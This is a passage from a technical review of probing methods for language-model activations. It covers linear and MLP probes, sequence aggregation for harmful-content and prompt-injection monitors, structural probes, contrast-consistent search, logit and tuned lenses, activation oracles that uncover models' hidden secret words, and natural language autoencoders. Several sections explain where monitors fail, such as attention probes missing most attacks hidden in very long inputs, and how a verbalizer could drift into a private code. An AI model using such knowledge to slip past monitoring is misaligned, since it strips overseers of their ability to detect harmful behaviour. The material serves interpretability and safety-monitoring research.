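This flexibility makes an MLP harder to fit. On an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values, whereas an MLP with 100 hidden units has about 410,000. The researcher also has more settings to choose. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the depth, the width, the learning rate and a penalty on the weights, and tried ten random combinations because a full search would have taken too long. The section after next discusses whether an MLP's high score comes from the activation or from the probe's own learning.

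Fitting an MLP isn't a convex problem, so different random starting values can lead to different probes. Kramár and colleagues fitted each of their designs 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with using the version in the middle of the validation ranking, this choice lowered weighted test error by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was only 0.003 because some designs improved much more than most.

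### Probes on SAE latents

Researchers hope that many latents in a sparse autoencoder correspond to recognisable concepts. If they do, a probe could use just a few latents, and people could see which concepts it relies on.

Kantamneni and colleagues built such probes for Gemma-2-9B, using existing autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They passed the last token's activation from each training example through the encoder and calculated the average value of every latent in each class. They then kept the $k$ latents whose averages differed most:

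$$\text{chosen latents} = \text{the } k \text{ values of } i \text{ with the largest } \lvert m_i^+ - m_i^- \rvert,$$

where $m_i^+$ and $m_i^-$ are the average values of latent $i$ on the positive and negative training examples. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the chosen latents. They used $k = 16$ for probes that are easy to inspect and $k = 128$ for better scores. They tested the method on 113 datasets, with results that a later section describes.

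The selection rule scores each latent separately by its difference in averages. In the two-number example, it would give the second number a score of zero and discard it, although including that number raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The rule also doesn't adjust for scale, so a latent that takes large values has an advantage over a more reliable one that takes small values.

Inspecting the latents does help to find correlates of the label. In one dataset, the label is whether an English text contains the phrase "living room". Of the eight latents that differed most between the classes, one was automatically described as "mentions of living rooms" and another as relating to objects and materials in scientific experiments. An ordinary linear probe could rely on a similar accidental correlation in the data, but nobody would notice it by reading the weights.

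### Probes on a whole sequence

A harmful request may take up one sentence of a long document. A probe that reads just the last token can detect the request only if the model has carried the relevant information to that token, so many monitoring probes read every token.

Such a probe transforms the activation of each token $j$ into $y_j$, scores it, usually with a weighted sum $s_j = v^\top y_j$, and combines the scores of all $n$ tokens into a single number $f$. The label applies to the whole input, so nobody has to mark which tokens are harmful. Training adjusts all the stages together to minimize the logistic loss on $\sigma(f + b)$.

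**Mean pooling** averages the scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j.$$

If the transformation leaves activations unchanged, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so the researcher can store one vector per input. If the transformation is an MLP, the two results generally differ, so the probe has to process every token before averaging.

**The exponential moving average** (EMA) keeps a running score that gives less and less weight to older tokens:

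$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j.$$

Kramár and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and credit the method to a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They train an ordinary mean-pooled probe and switch to the moving average only when they apply the probe to new inputs.

**Attention probes** learn which tokens should count most. Each head $m$ has a query vector $q_m$, which determines the weights, and a value vector $v_m$, which determines the scores:

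$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{m=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(q_m^\top y_j)\,(v_m^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_m^\top y_j)}.$$

The probe can update the numerator and denominator of its weighted average as each token arrives, without recalculating them for the whole text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a version that adds a learned bias toward earlier or later tokens. An extreme bias toward the end of the text makes it a last-token probe. If the query and the position bias are both zero, every token gets equal weight, which makes it a mean-pooled probe.

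Despite their generality, attention probes weren't consistently better in EleutherAI's tests. Mean-pooled probes beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean-pooled probes on the first collection but had no clear advantage over last-token probes on the second. They could in principle have imitated last-token probes, but training doesn't always find a good solution that a probe can express.

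**MultiMax**, a design by Kramár and colleagues, takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{m=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_m^\top y_j).$$

**The maximum of rolling means** averages the scores inside a sliding window of $r$ tokens and takes the highest average:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t \ge r}\ \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=t-r+1}^{t} s_j.$$

Kramár and colleagues take this plain version from McKenzie and colleagues (2025) and add attention, so that some tokens in a window count more than others. By default, they use ten heads and windows of ten tokens.

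A probe can use one aggregation during training and another on new inputs. A maximum passes the gradient through only one token per head, while a weighted average passes it through all of them. Kramár and colleagues trained some probes with soft attention weights, then used the maximum on new inputs.

### An example with 1,000 tokens

Suppose a probe flags an input when its final score is above zero. A text of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 10 adjacent tokens, each with a score of +6. Every other token scores −1. The mean is

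$$\frac{10(6) + 990(-1)}{1000} = -0.93,$$

so mean pooling misses the passage. The maximum and the 10-token rolling mean both give 6 and flag it.

Now suppose the text is harmless and a single stray token scores +6. The maximum is again 6, which causes a false alarm. The highest-scoring window contains the stray token and nine others, so the rolling mean is $(6 - 9)/10 = -0.3$, which is correctly below the threshold.

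The table adds the other two methods. For the moving average, it assumes that the high scores come well after the start of the text. For attention, it assumes one head whose query gives each +6 token $e^3$ (about 20) times the weight of a −1 token.

| Aggregation | Ten adjacent tokens at +6 | One stray token at +6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.93 | −0.99 |
| EMA with $\alpha = 0.5$, then maximum | 5.99 | 2.50 |
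| Attention, one head | 0.18 | −0.86 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | 6 | −0.3 |

Raising the threshold to 3 would correct the moving average's error, because the two texts have different average scores. Their maximum scores are the same, so no threshold on the maximum can separate them.

The attention probe gets both cases right at this length, but if the same ten harmful tokens sit in a text of a million tokens, the many small weights on harmless tokens together outweigh the few large ones, and the score falls to about −1. This dilution probably explains why an attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained only on short inputs missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones. Training on long inputs largely fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

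When a text is scored by its highest-scoring token, false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, while a text of a million tokens is almost certain to cause one.

The rolling mean does well in this example because the harmful tokens are adjacent and exactly fill the window. If they were 100 tokens apart, no window would contain more than one, so the rolling mean would be −0.3 and the probe would miss them, whereas the maximum would still be 6. Which aggregation works well therefore depends on how the signal is spread through the text. Researchers can check this by looking at token scores on known positive examples.

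### Do MLPs beat linear probes?

In their study of prompt injection, Dong and colleagues found that an MLP scored lower than a linear probe, even though an MLP can compute anything a linear probe can. The comparison also included a residual MLP, which adds a layer's input back to its output. Each probe read one token, either from a single layer or from three adjacent layers joined into one vector. The researchers repeated the comparison at four depths and tested every probe on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from training.

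| Probe | AUROC, one layer | AUROC, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.948–0.972 | 0.921–0.971 |
| MLP | 0.892–0.947 | 0.892–0.927 |
| Residual MLP | 0.810–0.955 | 0.888–0.936 |

The single-layer linear probe had the best average, 0.964, and its worst result, 0.948, was slightly above the plain MLP's best. Giving the linear probe activations from three layers lowered its average to 0.956. For this task, a researcher would have little reason to start with anything more complicated than the single-layer linear probe.

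The comparison is weaker evidence about MLPs in general, because all the probes had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, which may have suited the linear probe better. Dong and colleagues tested 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size on linear probes, but didn't run a similar search for the MLPs. The linear probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.970, so a poor setting can lower it by about 0.05, which is close to the gap between the linear and residual MLP averages.

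The scores also don't show why the MLPs did worse. They may have learned details of the training attacks that didn't carry over to new ones, in which case more varied data or a stronger penalty might help. Or they may have needed longer training. Comparing their training and test scores would help distinguish these explanations. The whole comparison consists of 24 runs on a single model, one for each combination of three probes, two kinds of input and four depths.

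*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to do well. A transformer reads its own activations partly through linear maps, including the matrix that turns the last activation into scores for the next token, so a weighted sum must be able to recover any feature the model reads this way.

To test a model without the constraint of a linear output layer, researchers trained a small transformer on modular division and used an MLP as its output instead. In one run, the model answered about 95% of validation problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations was correct on only about 20%. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

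The paper's argument is narrower than its title. Saurez and colleagues define the features in their theorem as features that a linear map can decode, so researchers can't use the theorem to determine whether a property such as deception is one of them. Their toy model also lacks the linear output that ordinary language models have, but it does show that a network can represent a property in a usable form that a linear probe mostly misses.

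In typical rather than best fits, Kramár and colleagues' best design had a weighted test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe. The nonlinear MLP may not account for all of this difference, because their attention, MultiMax and rolling-mean probes also change the aggregation, and the 1,000-token example shows that aggregation alone can determine whether a probe finds a short attack. Testing the MLP's contribution would require fitting each of those designs with and without it, and tuning both versions equally well.

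## Probes for structure, probes without labels, and readouts in words

The probes described so far output a class or a score for a single word or a whole text. But much of grammar consists of relations between words, which linguists draw as a parse tree that connects each word to the word it depends on. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that recovers this tree from the distances between activations.

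### A parse tree as a set of distances

In "The old dog barked", "the" and "old" both depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked". The distance between two words is the number of steps between them along these connections. "Dog" is one step from each of the other three words, which are all two steps from one another.

The structural probe is a matrix $B$. It predicts the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ as the squared length of the transformed difference between their activations:

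$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

Fitting looks for the $B$ that brings these predictions closest to the true distances $d_T$ in a collection of parsed sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big|,$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. A sentence has $|s|^2$ pairs of words, so dividing by that number stops long sentences from dominating.

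Suppose the four words have the activations below. The first three numbers encode the grammar, and the fourth encodes something unrelated. $B$ keeps only the first three.

| Word | Activation $h$ | $Bh$ |
|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| old | (0, 1, 0, −2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| barked | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Before the transformation, the squared distance is 50 between "old" and "dog" but only 6 between "old" and "barked", even though "old" is closer to "dog" in the tree. Afterwards, the two squared distances are 1 and 2, which match the tree, and the distances for the other four pairs match it too.

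To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. With the transformed activations, all three connections are correct. With the raw activations, the tree joins "the" to "dog", "old" to "barked" and "the" to "barked", and only the first is correct. The share of correct connections is called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS).

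Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better in practice, and the example shows a geometric reason. With ordinary distances, "dog" would have to lie halfway between "the" and "old", and also halfway between "the" and "barked". That would put "old" and "barked" at the same point, although they should be two steps apart. With squared distances, each connection can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so any tree fits if there are enough dimensions.

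To find which of two connected words depends on the other, which distances don't show, Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix so that the squared length of each word's transformed activation matches its depth, the number of steps from the root of the tree. "Barked" is the root here, so its depth is 0. In each connected pair, the deeper word depends on the other.

They tested the probe on ELMo and on BERT, a transformer language model from Google, using the Penn Treebank.

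| What the tree comes from | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors passed through a random, untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The fairest baseline is the untrained layer, which mixes in context but has learned nothing about English. BERT-large beats it by about 23 points. A full-size $B$ for BERT-large has over a million adjustable values, which might be enough for the probe itself to learn to parse, but two results suggest it did not. The probe did not clearly beat the tree that links each word to the next when it was given activations without real context, and reducing $B$ to 64 or 128 rows did not lower accuracy.

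A neural parser reading the same activations would almost certainly score higher, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge. They were testing a stricter hypothesis, that a single measure of distance reproduces the number of steps in the parse tree between every pair of words. This would help explain how a model makes a verb agree with its subject when other nouns come between them, because the subject is the noun closest to the verb in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, illustrates this with four sentences that have a growing number of such nouns. In BERT-large, the subject and verb stayed close in all four, although the predicted trees had errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

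The probe may also rely on word meaning. Dogs often bark, so a probe could connect "dog" and "barked" without any information about grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* finds that syntactic probes use statistical patterns in word meaning. Without those patterns, GPT-2 falls behind a simple baseline under one of the probes. BERT kept a lead of 20.4 UUAS points in one setting, so meaning probably doesn't explain all of its result.

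### Contrast-consistent search

Fitting a structural probe takes thousands of sentences that people have parsed. Labels for what a model knows are harder to get, because people can only label statements according to their own beliefs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that fits the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

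CCS starts with yes-or-no questions, each written out with both answers. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is $x^+$ and "Are cats mammals? No" is $x^-$. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records an activation $\phi$ for each.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts from each activation the average for its own group:

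$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-.$$

A linear probe of the same form as logistic regression then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, $p = \sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi+b)$. Instead of comparing the probabilities with labels, CCS minimises the average of

$$\underbrace{\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

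The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why CCS needs both terms. A probe trained only for consistency could output 0.5 for every statement, and one trained only for confidence could label every statement false.

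To answer a new question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ and says "yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on each test set with the probe's answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the better result. This uses a little information from the labels, and it prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50%.

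Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting for their tendency to favour one answer, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. They left a sixth model out of the averages because its makers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

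A more informative test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations still contained the right answers in a usable form when the output became less reliable.

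### Why a consistent direction need not be truth

The argument for CCS assumes that few features other than truth satisfy both terms of the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and take the probe

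$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1-h(q).$$

The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. Yet the probe outputs "yes" for "Is a cat a mineral?" because the question mentions an animal.

In a contrast pair, a text is true if the answer it gives matches the correct answer. The proof works because replacing "the correct answer" with any other yes-or-no fact about the question produces a feature with exactly the same structure, and therefore the same loss.

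The theorem shows only that such probes exist as functions. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might favour truth anyway, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had done well on the original prompts, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the 50 runs predicted the added word perfectly. Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a direction that marked only the word would have given them equal probabilities and a poor loss. The probe must have found a direction that combined the word with the label "positive" or "negative".

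In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and described her as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's position in general terms without giving her answer to each question. Almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts to which that position applied. This is a general problem because a character's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own knowledge.

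The consistency loss may not account for most of CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis in which a much simpler method was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. This method subtracts one normalised activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction in which these differences vary most. The result suggests that both methods find whatever is most prominent once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same hidden assumption, that the next most prominent feature is knowledge. The assumption often holds on ordinary prompts, which explains the good results of Burns and colleagues, but without labels researchers cannot directly tell when it fails.

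### The logit lens and the tuned lens

CCS still needs a researcher to write the questions. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs only the model's own vocabulary. It takes the activation at an earlier layer $\ell$ and applies the model's last step, a rescaling called LayerNorm followed by multiplication by the output matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

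The final activation is $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, so the lens in effect sets those additions to zero.

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favoured some tokens. Its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while those of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

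One cause is that later layers may add a roughly constant amount, which the logit lens leaves out. Another is that layers can hold the same information in different coordinates. Suppose, ignoring LayerNorm, that the output matrix uses the first number of an activation as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". A final activation of (4, 1) gives "Paris" a probability of 95%. If a middle layer holds the same information in reverse order, as (1, 4), the logit lens gives "Rome" 95% instead.

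The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the missing constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates. In the example, $A_\ell$ would swap the two numbers. Fitting minimises the divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones, so it can use any text, without labels. Belrose and colleagues report that the tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens and that its predictions are closer to the final output.

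The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model wouldn't express. But if a linear map can predict the final word from layer 10, the lens will show that word at layer 10, even if the model only computes it in a later layer. To test whether the lens and the model rely on the same features, Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's activations the directions that most influenced the lens. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

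A lens, like any probe, can miss information that is there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its activations. In ten cases, the vectors worked even though the logit lens couldn't decode the answer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of these cases, and no decoder in the study recovered it in the other five.

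Both lenses also output single tokens, which limits them for concepts that take more than one token, such as "living room". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead scores whole phrases by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing that direction with the activation.

### Decoders that answer questions

A language model can also describe an activation in sentences. The simplest approach, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a prompt, which a copy of the model then continues without any additional training. The results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), a model given a document's averaged activation and a question about the document's topic generated a reply that the document was empty. A prompt that introduced a scientific abstract recovered some topic information, but 100 of 500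 outputs degenerated into repetition.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to answer questions about another model's activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, a commercial language model first writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The researcher records the probed model's activations as it processes the prompt. The decoder then receives the activations and a question, and training raises the probability of the right answer.

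*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of task to the LatentQA training data. The first kind consists of seven classification tasks, rewritten as yes-or-no questions. In the second, the oracle predicts the tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The full set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end processor.

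The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After its second layer, the procedure adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This scaling gives activations from different layers a suitable size. It also discards the length of $v$, so the oracle receives only its direction.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions that it wouldn't reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that don't use internals.

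On questions with a fixed answer, the narrowly trained oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. The choice of metric affects such comparisons. When the original oracle was asked whether a model was being sycophantic, its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but the gap between its "Yes" and "No" scores still helped distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases.

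An oracle can also fail to detect a concept that a probe detects. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. Linear probes could predict the hidden concept from the studied models' activations, even when the text was unrelated to that concept. The argument for oracles is that they can be asked open-ended questions for which nobody has a labelled dataset, such as why a model is about to change its line of reasoning.

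### Where an answer comes from

The oracle may answer correctly while using little information hidden in the activation. It might reconstruct the input text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion, or guess from general knowledge.

One check is to ask the decoder about facts that the text doesn't contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced PersonaQA, a test of this kind. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. They then give the model only a name and ask the decoder about that person. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA decoders did not significantly beat chance in the original test. In their own version, oracles for three open-weight models reached about 14%, compared with about 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.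 The oracles were not trained on activations from the fine-tuned models, so they could not have learned the facts in training. The scores are low, but the activations may encode the facts only weakly, since the fine-tuned models themselves dropped from over 80% on open questions to near chance on yes-or-no versions.

Another check is to keep the tokens the same and change the text before them. If the oracle's answers don't change meaningfully, it is probably reading the tokens and not the context stored in the activations. Bauer and colleagues include this check in AObench, their set of tests for oracles.

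It is also useful to compare an oracle with a model that reads the text. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle and Qwen3-8B itself why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text, but only 1.26 with just the final activation. The oracle had been trained on questions and answers, which might explain part of its lead. A fairer baseline would be a second model given the same training with text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once early on and found similar performance, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

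Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps to filter out guesses. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers given in at least eight of ten samples, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Agreement doesn't rule out text inversion, since an oracle can reconstruct the same text in all ten samples.

### Natural language autoencoders

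LatentQA and its successors learn from answers that someone has to write or derive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces those answers with a reconstruction objective. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstructed activation match the original.

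This goal doesn't require the description to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a penalty for drifting from the starting model's language discourages this.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions contain knowledge that the probed model can't or won't state. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Qwen3-8B answered 32 versions of the question, given either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from it, and was more accurate with the descriptions on almost every version. The descriptions therefore provide something that prompting the model with the text does not, but the verbalizer is also a trained language model and may have worked out the answer itself. *On the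 Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise distinguishes the probed model's processing from the verbalizer's, and argues that some earlier results reflect the verbalizer's.

The autoencoders also work to some extent on modified models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied them without retraining to lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

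A description can be false even if the activation can be reconstructed well from it. For example, the verbalizer might write that the model believes it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the activation might instead encode that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Either feature would also distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, and would produce the same results in experiments meant to confirm the belief. Telling these explanations apart would require prompts where they differ, such as a realistic request that the model has good reason to think is a test.

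## Whether the score comes from the model or from the probe

A language model trained to describe activations may supply part of the answer itself, and an ordinary classifier can do the same to a lesser extent. Using a probe's high score to support a claim about the model therefore assumes that the probe beats a fair baseline on held-out data, and that the score comes from the model's representation rather than from what the probe learned. Researchers mostly agree on how to check the first assumption, but they disagree about whether the second makes sense.

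### What a simpler method would score

The lowest baseline always predicts the most common label. For part-of-speech tags this is far too easy to beat, because most words usually have the same tag each time they appear. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, tagged words just by looking them up in the training data and got 86% right in English and 72% in Marathi.

A randomly initialised network is often a harder baseline to beat. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through an untrained recurrent layer. A linear probe on that layer tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. Training the recurrent layers added less than one percentage point, although the gain in the first layer removed about a quarter of the errors.

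Random networks are a useful check on safety probes too. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes probes fitted on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred to other models without new labels. On Mistral-7B, the harmful-content probe had an AUROC of 0.77 and the sentiment probe 0.97. In a control with random initialisation, the figures were 0.63 and 0.51. An untrained network therefore gave nearly half of the harmful-content probe's margin over chance.

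The remaining baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used several of these in a study of what a user's query requires from an AI agent. Each query had three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks the agent to change something, such as a booking. A separate linear probe for each label read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. A query counted as correct only if all three labels were right. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

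The text-only classifiers were trained on the same 1,600 queries as the probes. The bag-of-words classifier used single words and pairs of adjacent words, and the n-gram classifier also used short strings of characters. A third classifier used sentence embeddings from E5, a separate pretrained encoder.

| Classifier | Main test, 920 queries | Misleading wording, 220 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
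| Bag-of-words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| N-gram | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

A classifier with no access to Llama achieved most of the probe's score on the main test. The second set of queries allows a more informative comparison because each query contains wording that suggests a wrong label. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the agent has to check a live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

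On these queries, the probe's lead over bag-of-words doubled from 11 to 22 points. Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62%, so the result isn't specific to Llama. But the Llama probe's accuracy also fell by 34 points, which suggests that, like bag-of-words, it had relied partly on wording that usually goes with a label.

There may be stronger text-only baselines than the bag-of-words and n-gram classifiers, which learned only from the 1,600 queries. Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone fitted a probe to it. A language model of similar size, fine-tuned on those queries, would be a fairer test of whether the probe has any advantage over reading the text. Choo and colleagues asked Llama itself for the labels, and it scored 68.0% on the main test, but they gave it only four labelled examples.

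### Control tasks

A probe can beat these baselines and still do much of the work itself. Suppose an activation contains the identity of the current word and nothing about grammar. A sufficiently flexible probe could read the word, memorise its usual tag from the training data, and score well. Control tasks measure how easily a probe can do this. Hewitt and Liang build one for part-of-speech tagging as follows:

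1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run".
4. Fit a new probe of the same design to these labels, using the same activations.
5. Score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise a tag for each word. It can do no better than chance on words that are missing from the training sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

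$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang got these results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

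Replacing the linear probe with a large MLP raises accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and on random tags by more than 21. The MLP's slightly higher score is therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds extra grammatical information in a non-linear form. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units makes the MLP much more selective and barely lowers its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting and was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, slightly lowers the selectivity of both large MLPs.

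Hewitt and Liang also fitted probes to a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, and the more accurate probe was less selective. The control version randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer beat a simpler bilinear probe on the real task by 92.3% to 89.0%, but it scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. The bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6, but choosing it for that reason would mean giving up structure that only the MLP could extract.

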